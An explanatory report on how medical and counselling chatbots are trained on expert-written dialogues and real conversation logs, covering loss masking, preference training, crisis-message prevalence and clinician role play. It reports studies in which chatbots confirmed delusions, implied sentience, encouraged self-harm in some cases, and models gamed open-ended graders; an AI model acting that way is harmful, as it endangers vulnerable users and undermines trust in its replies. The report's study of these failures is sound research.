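# Expert-Written Dialogues and Real Conversation Logs as Training Data for Medical and Counselling AI

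## The two sources of training conversations and how a model learns from them

People use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to talk about illness, suicide, delusions and other sensitive domains, meaning subjects where a poor reply can seriously harm the user. The replies come from a language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers shape these replies by training the model on example conversations, which they can pay professionals to write or take from real users' chats. Professionals can write careful answers, but they have to imagine the questions. Real users ask questions that a professional might not think of, but the answers in their chats are often mediocre.

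A user who tells a chatbot "I don't want to be here any more" could be expressing suicidal intent, or could be stuck in a job or a city they hate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that an ambiguous message can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress, so a good reply depends on the whole conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly agree on the aims of such a reply. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. In its protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic adds that Claude should remain supportive, because reducing isolation and helping people feel heard are part of stabilising a crisis. These aims leave most of the wording open, and the model has to learn from people's examples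 or feedback whether to ask directly about suicide, how soon to mention a crisis line, and what to do if the user has already called one.

### Who wrote the question and who wrote the answer

An expert-written dialogue is a conversation that professionals write or role-play as training data, often inventing both the user's side and the assistant's. For example, trained counsellors role-played the conversations in KokoroChat, a Japanese dataset that *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026) describes as the largest open counselling dataset.

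"Real conversations" can mean conversation logs or professional transcripts. A conversation log records a real user's exchange with an AI system. WildChat, for example, is a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A professional transcript records a real conversation between a patient or client and a human professional. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) uses therapy sessions that professional transcribers typed up from audio recordings. The collection holds 243,407 utterances, an average of about 151 per session, counting both speakers. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, which averaged only four to five user messages each, even after they removed those in which the user never wrote back.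 A therapy client also speaks aloud to a person who can hear their voice and will probably see them again. Someone using a chatbot at two in the morning may have chosen it because it is not a person, so a therapist's reply copied into the chat could seem strange to them.

Published classifications tend to obscure these differences. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026), a systematic review, groups expert-written dialogues with AI-generated ones. *Multilingual KokoroChat* groups role play by counsellors with records from real counselling platforms, since humans produced both. Both groupings are reasonable, but neither shows who produced which side of the conversation, so the table below lists the two sides separately.

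| | An expert produced the reply | Whoever or whatever answered at the time produced the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A real person produced the user's turn | Professional transcripts; messages from logs that a clinician answers afresh | Conversation logs such as WildChat |
| A writer produced the user's turn | Expert-written dialogues such as KokoroChat | Invented messages that a volunteer or a model answers |

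The lower right cell describes real datasets, though it looks odd. For *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 13,500 volunteers to write and rate messages in both roles, and released 161,443 messages. Much synthetic dialogue also belongs there, with a language model as the writer.

Developers can combine real user messages with expert replies, because the two can be chosen separately. For example, a developer can take a message that someone sent a chatbot at two in the morning, keep its typing errors, and ask a clinician to write a better reply than the chatbot's. This works well for the last exchange of a conversation. If the clinician rewrites an earlier reply, the user's next message may no longer make sense, because the user was responding to the old one.

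### Supervised fine-tuning

Before any of this training, a developer has a base model, which has learned to predict the next token of a vast amount of text. A base model continues a text and does not reliably answer it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a quiz question, which a base model may follow with more quiz questions. Post-training is the further training that turns this predictor into an assistant, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects demonstrations, which are example replies for the model to imitate, and adjusts the model to make those replies more probable. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

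L = − Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the t-th token of the conversation, and p is the probability the model assigns to it based on all the tokens before it. The mask mₜ is 1 if the token belongs to an assistant's reply and 0 if it belongs to the user. The loss is the sum of −log p(reply token | conversation so far) over the reply tokens only.

A clinician's demonstration might begin "Are you safe", with each word counted as one token. If the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.01, they add 1.61, 0.69 and 4.61 to the loss (using natural logarithms), for a total of 6.91. Most of the loss comes from "safe" because the model gave it the lowest probability. If training raises that probability to 0.1, the total falls to 4.61. The user's message adds nothing to the loss, but the probability of each word in the reply depends on it.

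*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers mask the user's turns because the model needs to learn to respond, and training it to predict users' questions wastes training signal and can lead it to memorise them. With the mask, the two choices in the table affect training differently, since the source of the replies determines what the model learns to write and the source of the user's turns determines the situations in which it learns to write it. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), similarly says that the model learns from the completions and that the best prompts resemble the tasks the developer cares about.

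The training loss doesn't measure whether a reply is good. It gives each token of a careless reply in a log the same weight as each token of a clinician's reply. Supervised fine-tuning on raw WildChat would therefore teach a new model to imitate GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, including their bad answers.

In longer conversations, the developer must also decide which assistant replies to train on. Lambert describes two conventions, one that includes every assistant reply in the loss and one that includes only the last. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses both. The version of the model that answers directly trains on every reply, while the version that reasons first trains only on the final reply, with each long conversation split into up to five examples. Training only on the final reply is attractive for sensitive domains because a developer can keep a log's mediocre earlier replies as context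 and train only on a final reply that a clinician wrote. It may also reduce exposure bias, the mismatch that arises when a model learns from ideal earlier replies but must continue from its own.

A developer can also reverse the mask and compute the loss on the users' messages, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) does. The resulting model imitates users and can stand in for them. For this purpose, a log is useful mainly for its users' messages, and the quality of the old replies matters much less.

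### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Preference training uses comparisons between replies instead of a single correct reply. Someone reads two or more replies to the same conversation and marks the better one, and the developer trains on these judgements, called preference data. In the classic version, a separate reward model learns to give each reply a score r. Its loss is −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the better reply two points higher, it gives the human's choice a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13; if it scores that reply two points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Direct preference optimisation, which *WildTrace* (2026) lists among the standard techniques, omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Clinicians can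 make the comparisons, though they will not always agree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. Logs can supply real messages for the model to answer and, less directly, users' reactions. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that logs contain no explicit labels or comparisons, but that a user's next message often shows that a reply failed. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on real user interactions. Users' reactions are a less reliable signal in sensitive domains, because a user with a delusion may respond warmly to a reply that affirms it.

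In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In mathematics and coding, the grader can be a program that checks the answer. No program can check whether a reply to a suicidal user is good, so the grader has to be a reward model, or another language model that follows instructions or an expert-written rubric. This stage needs prompts, which can come from logs, and a grader, which can apply a standard set by experts. It doesn't need example replies. Anthropic describes using reinforcement learning for Claude's replies about suicide and self-harm. The company bases its standard for an appropriate reply on human preference data and on data generated from its own thinking about Claude's character, and in-house experts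 advise on which behaviours to encourage. The method's weakness is that a model can learn to score higher without giving better replies.

### From InstructGPT to current practice

The method that made these three steps standard already combined real questions with commissioned answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI first asked contractors to write some. Some of these were based on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. OpenAI trained an early version of InstructGPT on this material, put it online, and collected the prompts that customers typed into it. Customers repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI could train on their prompts. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations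 and ranked the models' outputs.

The contractors were not medical experts, but if they stand in for experts, the data fill all four cells of the table. For supervised fine-tuning, the contractors' answers covered 11,295 prompts written by contractors and 1,430 from customers. For the reward model, contractors ranked model outputs for 6,623 prompts written by contractors and 26,584 from customers. The customers' share of prompts rose from 11% in fine-tuning to 80% for the reward model, and all 31,144 training prompts for reinforcement learning came from customers. The figure of 11,295 overstates how much the contractors invented, because the team made several training examples from one instruction by varying the sample questions and answers that went with it.

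The labels on these prompts suggest that people may leave out sensitive subjects when they invent prompts. Sensitive content appeared in 0.9% of the training prompts for supervised fine-tuning, most of them written by contractors, and in 6.9% of those for the reward model, most of them from customers. This is weak evidence because the labelling scheme changed during the project, not every prompt received every label, and OpenAI had asked the contractors for variety, not difficult subjects. When contractors answered real prompts, they could misread what the writer wanted, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. This could easily happen with a message such as "I don't want to be here any more".

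Labellers preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. To compare training data, Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples of each. Labellers preferred these models to the version of InstructGPT that had only had supervised fine-tuning, on about 13,000 examples, in 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons respectively. Ouyang and colleagues partly attribute this to the mix of tasks. Public collections favour tasks such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. This is a reasonable argument for training on what people ask, but the answers differed as well as the prompts, so the experiment cannot show how much the real prompts contributed.

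General post-training has since moved away from hand-written answers. According to Lambert, human-written datasets of about 10,000 examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT's release, but large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks. In 2024, the open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million mostly synthetic demonstrations. In 2025, DeepSeek R1's training put much more weight on reinforcement learning with checkable answers. By 2026, several developers were training specialist models separately and then distilling them into one. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

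*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent Amazon training pipeline in unusual detail. The pipeline's supervised stage uses 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, with no new human annotation, and 60.8% of the tokens count towards the loss after masking. Seven stages of reinforcement learning follow. The first six target reasoning, coding, instruction-following and tool use. The seventh trains on preferences for open-ended replies, and it comes last because a model can game a judge of open-ended quality more easily than any other grader. Replies to someone in distress are also open-ended, so the methods behind most recent progress do not transfer to them easily.

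Developers still hire experts for sensitive domains. For its October 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians, whose work included writing ideal responses to mental-health prompts and rating replies from different models. It also used data from real conversations, among other sources, to identify where risks arose. Clinicians judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clinicians' work. OpenAI does not state whether it used the ideal responses as demonstrations, as a grading standard, or both.

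## Measuring what people ask and what each source leaves out

A team should find out what its users ask before it pays clinicians to write dialogues or starts collecting more logs. Otherwise its training set may contain hundreds of clear questions about diabetes but no examples of a user mentioning, halfway through a chat about a cover letter, that they have stopped taking their lithium. The team samples conversations, classifies them, arranges the classes into a taxonomy of situations, and compares how often each situation occurs in real use and in the training set.

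### Sampling, classifying and comparing

The sample should be random, but the team must choose whether to draw users, conversations or messages. The choice matters because a few conversations are extremely long. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The median conversation had 14 messages, while the mean was about 82. A random sample of messages from these logs would come mostly from the long conversations, while sampling by conversation would bring in many short ones.

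Conversations gathered for another purpose give a misleading picture of how common each situation is. For some of its stress tests, Anthropic uses conversations that users sent in through a feedback button. OpenAI built its mental-health test set around cases that its models were handling badly, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. Both collections are still good for finding failures.

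A team with no logs of its own may turn to a public collection such as WildChat, but WildChat skews towards casual and creative use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers tested their classification questions on WildChat before Anthropic applied them to about 250,000 Claude conversations per research group. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations.

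Language models now do most of the classifying by answering a fixed set of questions about each conversation, and the wording of those questions can change the result. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will always find one, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. The appendix recommends fixed categories for counting. Open-ended clusters help researchers see what each category contains, but two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Giving each conversation only one label loses information, since roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai covered several topics as of May 2026.

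In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) built HealthChat-11K, a dataset of health conversations, from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of about a million conversations each. They first removed conversations that were toxic or not in English. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then filtered out those that were academic, fictional, sexually explicit or not about health, which left about 37,000. A stricter filter cut these to 16,000, and removing duplicates and mostly off-topic conversations left 11,000, containing 25,000 user messages. A public-health expert checked a test set of 300 conversations and would have left out about 15% of those Gemini included (a precision of 0.85). The toxicity filter may also have removed some messages about self-harm, which would make the dataset a poor guide to emergencies.

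Two clinicians helped design the taxonomy, which places each conversation in one of 21 specialties, such as cardiology or mental health. Each user message gets one or more codes for what the user is doing, such as describing symptoms, asking about treatment or disagreeing. OpenAI's taxonomies for sensitive conversations also describe ideal and undesired replies, so the company can use them for both measurement and training.

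A team can compare its training set with real conversations by checking how often each kind of question appears. In HealthChat-11K, about 23% of messages asking for a treatment recommendation are leading questions, which propose an answer, as in "Will this drug work for my eczema?" If only 20 of the 1,000 treatment questions in a clinician-written set were leading, the team would have to add about 273 more leading questions to reach 23%. Matching shares this way makes sense for ordinary situations but yields too few examples of dangerous ones. By OpenAI's estimates, 10,000 messages with the same mix as ChatGPT's traffic would include about one that suggested psychosis or mania. For these situations, the team should set a minimum number of examples based on how much harm a bad reply could do.

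### How common dangerous conversations are

OpenAI published the best-known estimates in October 2025. They cover users active in a given week and the messages sent to ChatGPT.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit ideation or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

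Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applies these percentages to more than 800 million weekly users, which gives about 560,000 people a week who show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis and says they may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change. The categories overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. Of the two suicide figures, only the share of messages includes implicit signs.

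Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis. In 0.076%, Claude's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. These rates don't show that Claude's users are in more distress than ChatGPT's, because a conversation contains many messages and severe vulnerability covers more than suicide or psychosis.

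Milder distress is far more common than signs of psychosis or mania. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who donated their ChatGPT histories and completed a depression questionnaire. A language model labelled 16,618 (8.9%) as health and another 6,639 (3.5%) as mental health. The mental-health share averaged 5.7% among the 195 people with at least moderate depressive symptoms and 3.1% among the rest. The researchers did not validate the labels clinically, but even if many were wrong, there would still be hundreds of ordinary conversations about health for each one that suggests psychosis or mania.

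### Finding the rare cases

If 0.01% of messages suggest psychosis or mania, a random sample of 10,000 messages will contain one on average. It will contain none 37% of the time, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times is about 0.37. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team needs n messages such that

1 − 0.9999ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which gives n ≈ 30,000. One example is of little use for training, so teams use a classifier to search for more.

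A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other messages that it does not flag. A million messages would include 100 true cases, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity would flag 90 of them. The number of false flags depends on the specificity.

| Specificity | False flags per million messages | Share of flags that are correct | Flagged messages read per true case |
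|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 112 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 8.3% | 12 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 47% | 2 |

To collect 500 true cases, a team would need to run the classifier on about 5.6 million messages. Reviewers would then read about 56,000 flagged messages at 99% specificity, or 6,100 at 99.9%. Reviewing messages is a constraint even for a large company. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing ChatGPT messages it has to review.

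False flags also make prevalence hard to estimate. At 99% specificity, the classifier flags about 1% of all messages, which is 100 times the true rate. The team can subtract the false flags it expects, but a small error in the assumed specificity can make the corrected estimate badly wrong. If the team assumes 99% and the actual specificity is 98.9%, the corrected estimate is 0.12%, twelve times the true rate. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its post gives no error rates for its own classifiers, so readers cannot tell how far off the 0.01% estimate might be.

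Current language models can achieve a specificity well above 99%, at least on some material. Moore and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash score every message from 0 to 10 for each of 28 behaviours, and for suicidal or violent thoughts they counted only scores of 9 or 10. Gemini flagged 81 messages as suicidal, and two researchers who read them all confirmed 69. Of the 133 it flagged as violent, they confirmed 82. If users wrote about half of the 391,562 messages in these logs, the 12 false flags for suicidal thoughts imply a specificity above 99.99%. Other behaviours were much harder to label. On whether the chatbot misrepresented its abilities, Gemini's labels agreed with the researchers' only slightly more often than chance would predict.

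Such a strict threshold misses more true cases, probably indirect ones most of all. Moore and colleagues point out that people have many euphemisms for suicide. A training set built from flagged messages could therefore contain many explicit statements but few like "I don't want to be here any more".

Searching in stages reduces the work but misses more cases. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations before a larger one rated the rest, and the small model kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. If the larger model caught 90% of those, the two together would catch about 81%. A team could instead search only conversations about health. If these made up 12.4% of traffic, as in the donated histories, and contained every true case, the rate of true cases among them would be about eight times as high. At 99% specificity, reviewers would then read about 15 flagged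 messages per true case, down from 112. But this search would miss relevant messages in conversations about other subjects, such as a mention of lithium in a chat about a cover letter.

Predicting which users are unwell works worse than finding particular messages. Sehgal and colleagues tried to predict from people's language who had at least moderate depressive symptoms. Of the people they flagged, 34% had such symptoms, which is only a little better than the 25% expected from choosing participants at random. They concluded that the method was not good enough for screening.

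### What real users do that writers may not imagine

No study here compares logs with expert-written dialogues on the same subjects, so it is partly an inference that writers leave these things out. The most plausible omission is questions that lack context. A clinician who invents a patient's question knows which details a diagnosis depends on and will be inclined to include them, but real users often don't know which details matter. In one HealthChat-11K conversation, the user asked how to reduce the level of something in a lab result and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said that nothing could be done. User messages averaged 24 tokens, and 55% of conversations had only one user message. Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, so a model that needs more details will usually have to ask for them. Mental health was a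 partial exception, because users there often began by describing their main concern.

Leading questions are common and sometimes dangerous. Paruchuri and colleagues found at least one in about a third of conversations that asked for a treatment recommendation. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these questions. One judged that 26 proposed an inappropriate treatment and the other 28, but they agreed on only 18. In one conversation, a parent wanted to perform a medical procedure on their child at home. The chatbot correctly replied that only professionals should do it, but then explained how. A writer testing medical knowledge would more naturally ask which treatment is best, so a model trained on that writer's questions would get little practice at rejecting bad suggestions.

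Users may also be less cooperative with a chatbot than role players are with each other. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites research in which dermatologists secretly wrote a chatbot's replies. People sent these disguised experts more messages than they sent language models, thanked them more and answered more of their questions. In HealthChat-11K, only 1.23% of conversations contained a positive reaction from the user, and 1.99% contained disagreement or another negative reaction. Users often left after reacting, although those who disagreed were about as likely to disagree again as to leave. When two counsellors act out a session, the one playing the user is probably more patient, partly because both know the session is supposed to continue.

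Slow escalation is even harder to invent. Moore and colleagues collected their logs through a survey and a support group for people whom chatbots had harmed emotionally. Some users had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of user messages, and the chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of chatbot messages. Conversations lasted over 50% longer after such a claim than after other messages, though this is only a correlation. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%.

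These participants volunteered because something had gone wrong, so the percentages describe severe cases rather than chatbot use in general. Sharma and colleagues' random sample nevertheless contained similar patterns. In most of the groups of conversations where Claude's replies could distort a user's view of reality, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Some users moved from a first suspicion to an elaborate story of persecution over 30 to 50 exchanges, and asked Claude to confirm each step. A dataset of short dialogues could teach a model to respond well to a fully formed delusion but give it no examples of one developing gradually over dozens of exchanges.

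Real conversations also mix problems that a commissioning brief would keep separate. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal ideation and other mental-health concerns, notes that people disclose distress to chatbots they already use for writing or everyday questions, without first choosing a mental-health service. Conversely, users of Therabot, a counselling chatbot trained on expert-written dialogues, asked it medical questions that its developers had not expected. Such a mixture can be hard to see in a single message. Sehgal and colleagues observe that someone who returns month after month with the same worry may look ordinary in each exchange.

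### What logs leave out and writers can add

A log contains only what people have already asked an existing product, so the most serious gap is rare emergencies. If one in 10,000 messages suggested psychosis or mania, and one in 1,000 of those came from a new mother with her baby in the room, a team would expect to find one such message in every 10 million. A psychiatrist could write 20 such conversations. Public collections of logs cover these cases especially poorly. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that datasets of general chatbot use miss both the long conversations of vulnerable people and the emotional dynamics within them.

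People who do not use a product are missing from its logs. Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) reports that about one in eight young Americans ask chatbots for mental-health advice, based on a nationally representative survey that also included those who don't. Surveys like this can help check the logs, but they can't supply the wording of the questions. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be at least 18, so its logs should contain very few conversations with children and would be of little use to a company planning a service for teenagers. Users who opt out of training are missing as well.

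Research on logs also mostly covers English. HealthChat-11K excludes every other language, and Moore and colleagues set aside eight logs because they were not in English. A company's own logs will cover more languages, but may hold too few conversations in less widely spoken ones to include any emergencies. Clinicians who work in those languages can write the missing dialogues. They also know which services exist locally and how people there talk about suicide, which a translation from English would often get wrong.

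Nobody has logs of a product before its launch. *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026), an excerpt from the health news site STAT published by Information for Practice, points out that the best-known prevalence estimates come mostly from text. People are only beginning to talk to chatbots aloud, but experts can write spoken conversations in advance, including ones with crying or long silences. Logs can also go out of date when the model improves, because users may ask a less helpful chatbot for clarification more often.

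Expert writers do best when the team can list what is missing, whether by diagnosis, age group, language or type of emergency. The developers of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, used a list this way to generate simulated dialogues about thousands of conditions. Writers are much less likely to fill a gap that nobody has noticed. An experienced psychiatrist could write a convincing grandiose delusion, but might not think to write a user like the one in Moore and colleagues' study, who asked a chatbot for a ritual message to preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another.

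## Commissioning dialogues from clinicians and counsellors

A team that knows which situations its data lacks can pay clinicians and counsellors to write dialogues covering them. The team first needs a behaviour policy, a document that sets out how the model should reply in each kind of situation. Otherwise each writer will follow their own habits, and the model will learn a mixture of them.

### The behaviour policy and the grid of scenarios

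*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which annotators ranked possible replies to messages about self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues blame underspecified instructions, which can leave annotators to fall back on their own biases. Clinical training would not necessarily have prevented the mistake, since a crisis counsellor in Ohio might well have chosen the same number. A line in the policy could have prevented it, such as one telling writers to name a hotline only if they know the user's country. One of the model replies that OpenAI published in October 2025 tells the user to text 988 if they are in the United States.

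Mu and colleagues use a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which assigns a type of reply to each category. In their simplified example, the model should write a story in which a character dies by suicide if a user asks for one. If a user asks for a painless method, or says that they want to end it all, the model should give a "soft refusal", which acknowledges the person's feelings and declines to provide a method. This is too coarse for a counselling product, because someone who says they want to die may not have asked for anything the model could refuse. A usable policy would also need to specify how to respond to that person. OpenAI has outside mental-health experts review its definitions and policies before it trains on them.

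The team then builds a grid by crossing the situations in the policy with the factors that should change the reply. Twelve situations, three age groups, three countries and four ways of raising the subject (openly, by hints, in passing, or late in a long chat) make 432 cells, or 1,296 dialogues at three per cell. Clinicians can remove the combinations that make no sense. The grid should also include harmless messages that resemble dangerous ones, such as a complaint that a commute is "killing me", or the model may learn to treat every mention of death as an emergency.

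The balance between cells also matters. When Mu and colleagues trained a model on prompts with about four times as many safe requests as self-harm messages, it replied to the self-harm messages in a poor style. Its style improved when they made the two groups roughly equal in size.

### Role play and the Polaris protocol

One clinician can write both sides of a dialogue, or two people can play the parts. Solo writing is easier to organise, and the writer can steer the conversation to the situation specified in the grid. But a solo writer already knows what the patient is hiding, so the clinician in the dialogue will tend to ask the right question straight away. In role play, the person playing the clinician has to find this out by asking. This is a plausible reason to prefer role play, but confirming it would take a trial that commissioned the same scenarios both ways.

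Hippocratic AI, a company that builds healthcare agents, used role play for a system that phones patients about routine matters, such as how they are managing after treatment for heart failure. Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024), in *Polaris*, describe how the company collected its conversations. In Polaris, a main language model talks to the patient while specialist models check medicines, lab results and other details and pass it instructions. The procedure went roughly as follows:

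1. Clinicians wrote a script of objectives for each type of call. The heart-failure script tells the caller to confirm the patient's identity, go through their medicines and doses, and ask whether they have gained more than two pounds in a day or five in a week.
2. The team invented patients. Mary Adams, born in 1950, has heart failure, takes four drugs and has a set of recent lab results.
3. Registered nurses held the calls with patient actors. The actors had instructions to be difficult, for instance by mispronouncing drug names, claiming to take the wrong dose, or answering a question about blood pressure with a blood-sugar reading. The nurses played an ideal nurse and could depart from the order of the script. They also marked the points at which a specialist model should step in.
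4. After training on these calls, the model took the nurse's place. Nurses reviewed its replies and rewrote some of the poor ones.
5. Nurses then ranked several candidate replies from the model, putting medical safety first. If none was acceptable, they wrote an ideal reply, and the team recorded it as better than all the others.

The fourth step is the one most worth copying. A nurse who writes replies from scratch cannot know which of them the model would have got right anyway, but a nurse who corrects the model spends the time on mistakes it really makes. The actor also reacts to the model's wording, which may be stranger than a nurse's. (Mukherjee and colleagues separately trained the model on its own generated replies to reduce exposure bias.)

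The calls often lasted more than 20 minutes, with several dozen turns on each side. The team turned a call with n nurse turns into n training examples. The tenth example contains the instructions, the first nine exchanges and the patient's next message, all of which are masked so that the loss is computed only on the nurse's tenth reply. The team used separate examples because the instructions changed from turn to turn as the specialist models marked tasks as complete and added new ones, although training on the whole call in one pass would have taken less compute.

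Splitting a call into a separate example for each exchange takes considerably more computation than training on the whole call in one pass, because each example repeats the earlier exchanges. If a call has 40 exchanges of 60 tokens each, one pass covers 2,400 tokens. The 40 separate examples contain 60 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 49,200 tokens, about 20 times as many, not counting the instructions. They also provide less variety than 40 calls would. A hundred such calls would yield 4,000 examples but only 100 patients, so a team should judge coverage by the number of conversations. It should also keep all the examples from one conversation in either the training set or the test set, so that the model isn't tested on patients from its training data.

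Even with difficult actors, the patients in Polaris were probably easier than real ones. The actors' instructions were designed to trigger the specialist models, so the actors were difficult in ways the designers had planned for. In one published training excerpt, the patient enjoys gardening, makes his own pesto, uses wholegrain pasta, watches his salt and has no health concerns to raise. The actors and nurses also both had the patient's profile, while a general-purpose chatbot usually starts with no medical record. Hippocratic AI's evaluation could easily have missed this problem, because the more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians who tested Polaris were also posing as patients.

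A team can make its simulated patients less ideal by starting role plays with real messages from logs. It can also give the actor playing the patient facts to reveal only if the clinician asks, and let the actor leave when a reply annoys them.

### When experts disagree

OpenAI's experts agreed on 71–77% of their verdicts, but two people who flipped coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

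κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If raters call half of all replies desirable, pₑ is 0.5, and 74% agreement gives a kappa of (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48, a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. The ends of OpenAI's range give kappas of 0.42 and 0.54. These figures depend heavily on the balance of labels, which OpenAI did not publish. If raters called 80% of replies desirable, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.19.

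Suppose that each reply has a correct verdict, that desirable and undesirable replies are equally hard to judge, and that clinicians make mistakes independently. Agreement of 74% then implies that each clinician is right about 85% of the time, since 0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.74. A majority vote of three would be right about 94% of the time, which is a good reason to have several people review each dialogue. But some disagreements are differences of clinical opinion, and a vote on those only shows which opinion is more common among the reviewers.

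Differences between writers are hard to see in demonstrations, because each prompt usually comes with only one reply. If 60% of the writers would first ask directly about suicide and 40% would first give a crisis line, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model to do each in about those proportions. Two users who send the same message could then get different replies by chance. The model could also link a writer's habits to an irrelevant feature of the dialogues. For example, if one psychiatrist writes all the dialogues with teenagers, the model may learn that psychiatrist's habits as the way to talk to teenagers.

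Some differences are arbitrary, and the policy can settle them. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, worked with nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital. One said that some surgeons ask patients to return the day after an operation and others the following week. He thought the hospital would want everyone to give the same answer. Other differences depend on the patient. Another surgeon would vary his advice on swimming because rural patients swim in borewells and city patients in pools. The prompt then has to include where the patient lives, or the training data will contain contradictory answers to the same question.

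### When the model writes better than the expert

Training models on expert demonstrations clearly made sense when experts wrote much better replies than models did. OpenAI tested whether experts still do as part of HealthBench, its 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some conversations were generated synthetically and others came from people trying to make models fail. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who wrote rubrics with 48,562 criteria in total. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives factual accuracy and appropriate escalation as examples. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and GPT-4.1 judges whether a reply meets it.

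OpenAI compared replies that physicians wrote unaided, model answers that physicians edited, and unedited model answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the result changed between two generations of models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* and OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describe similar comparisons that OpenAI has since run with newer models.

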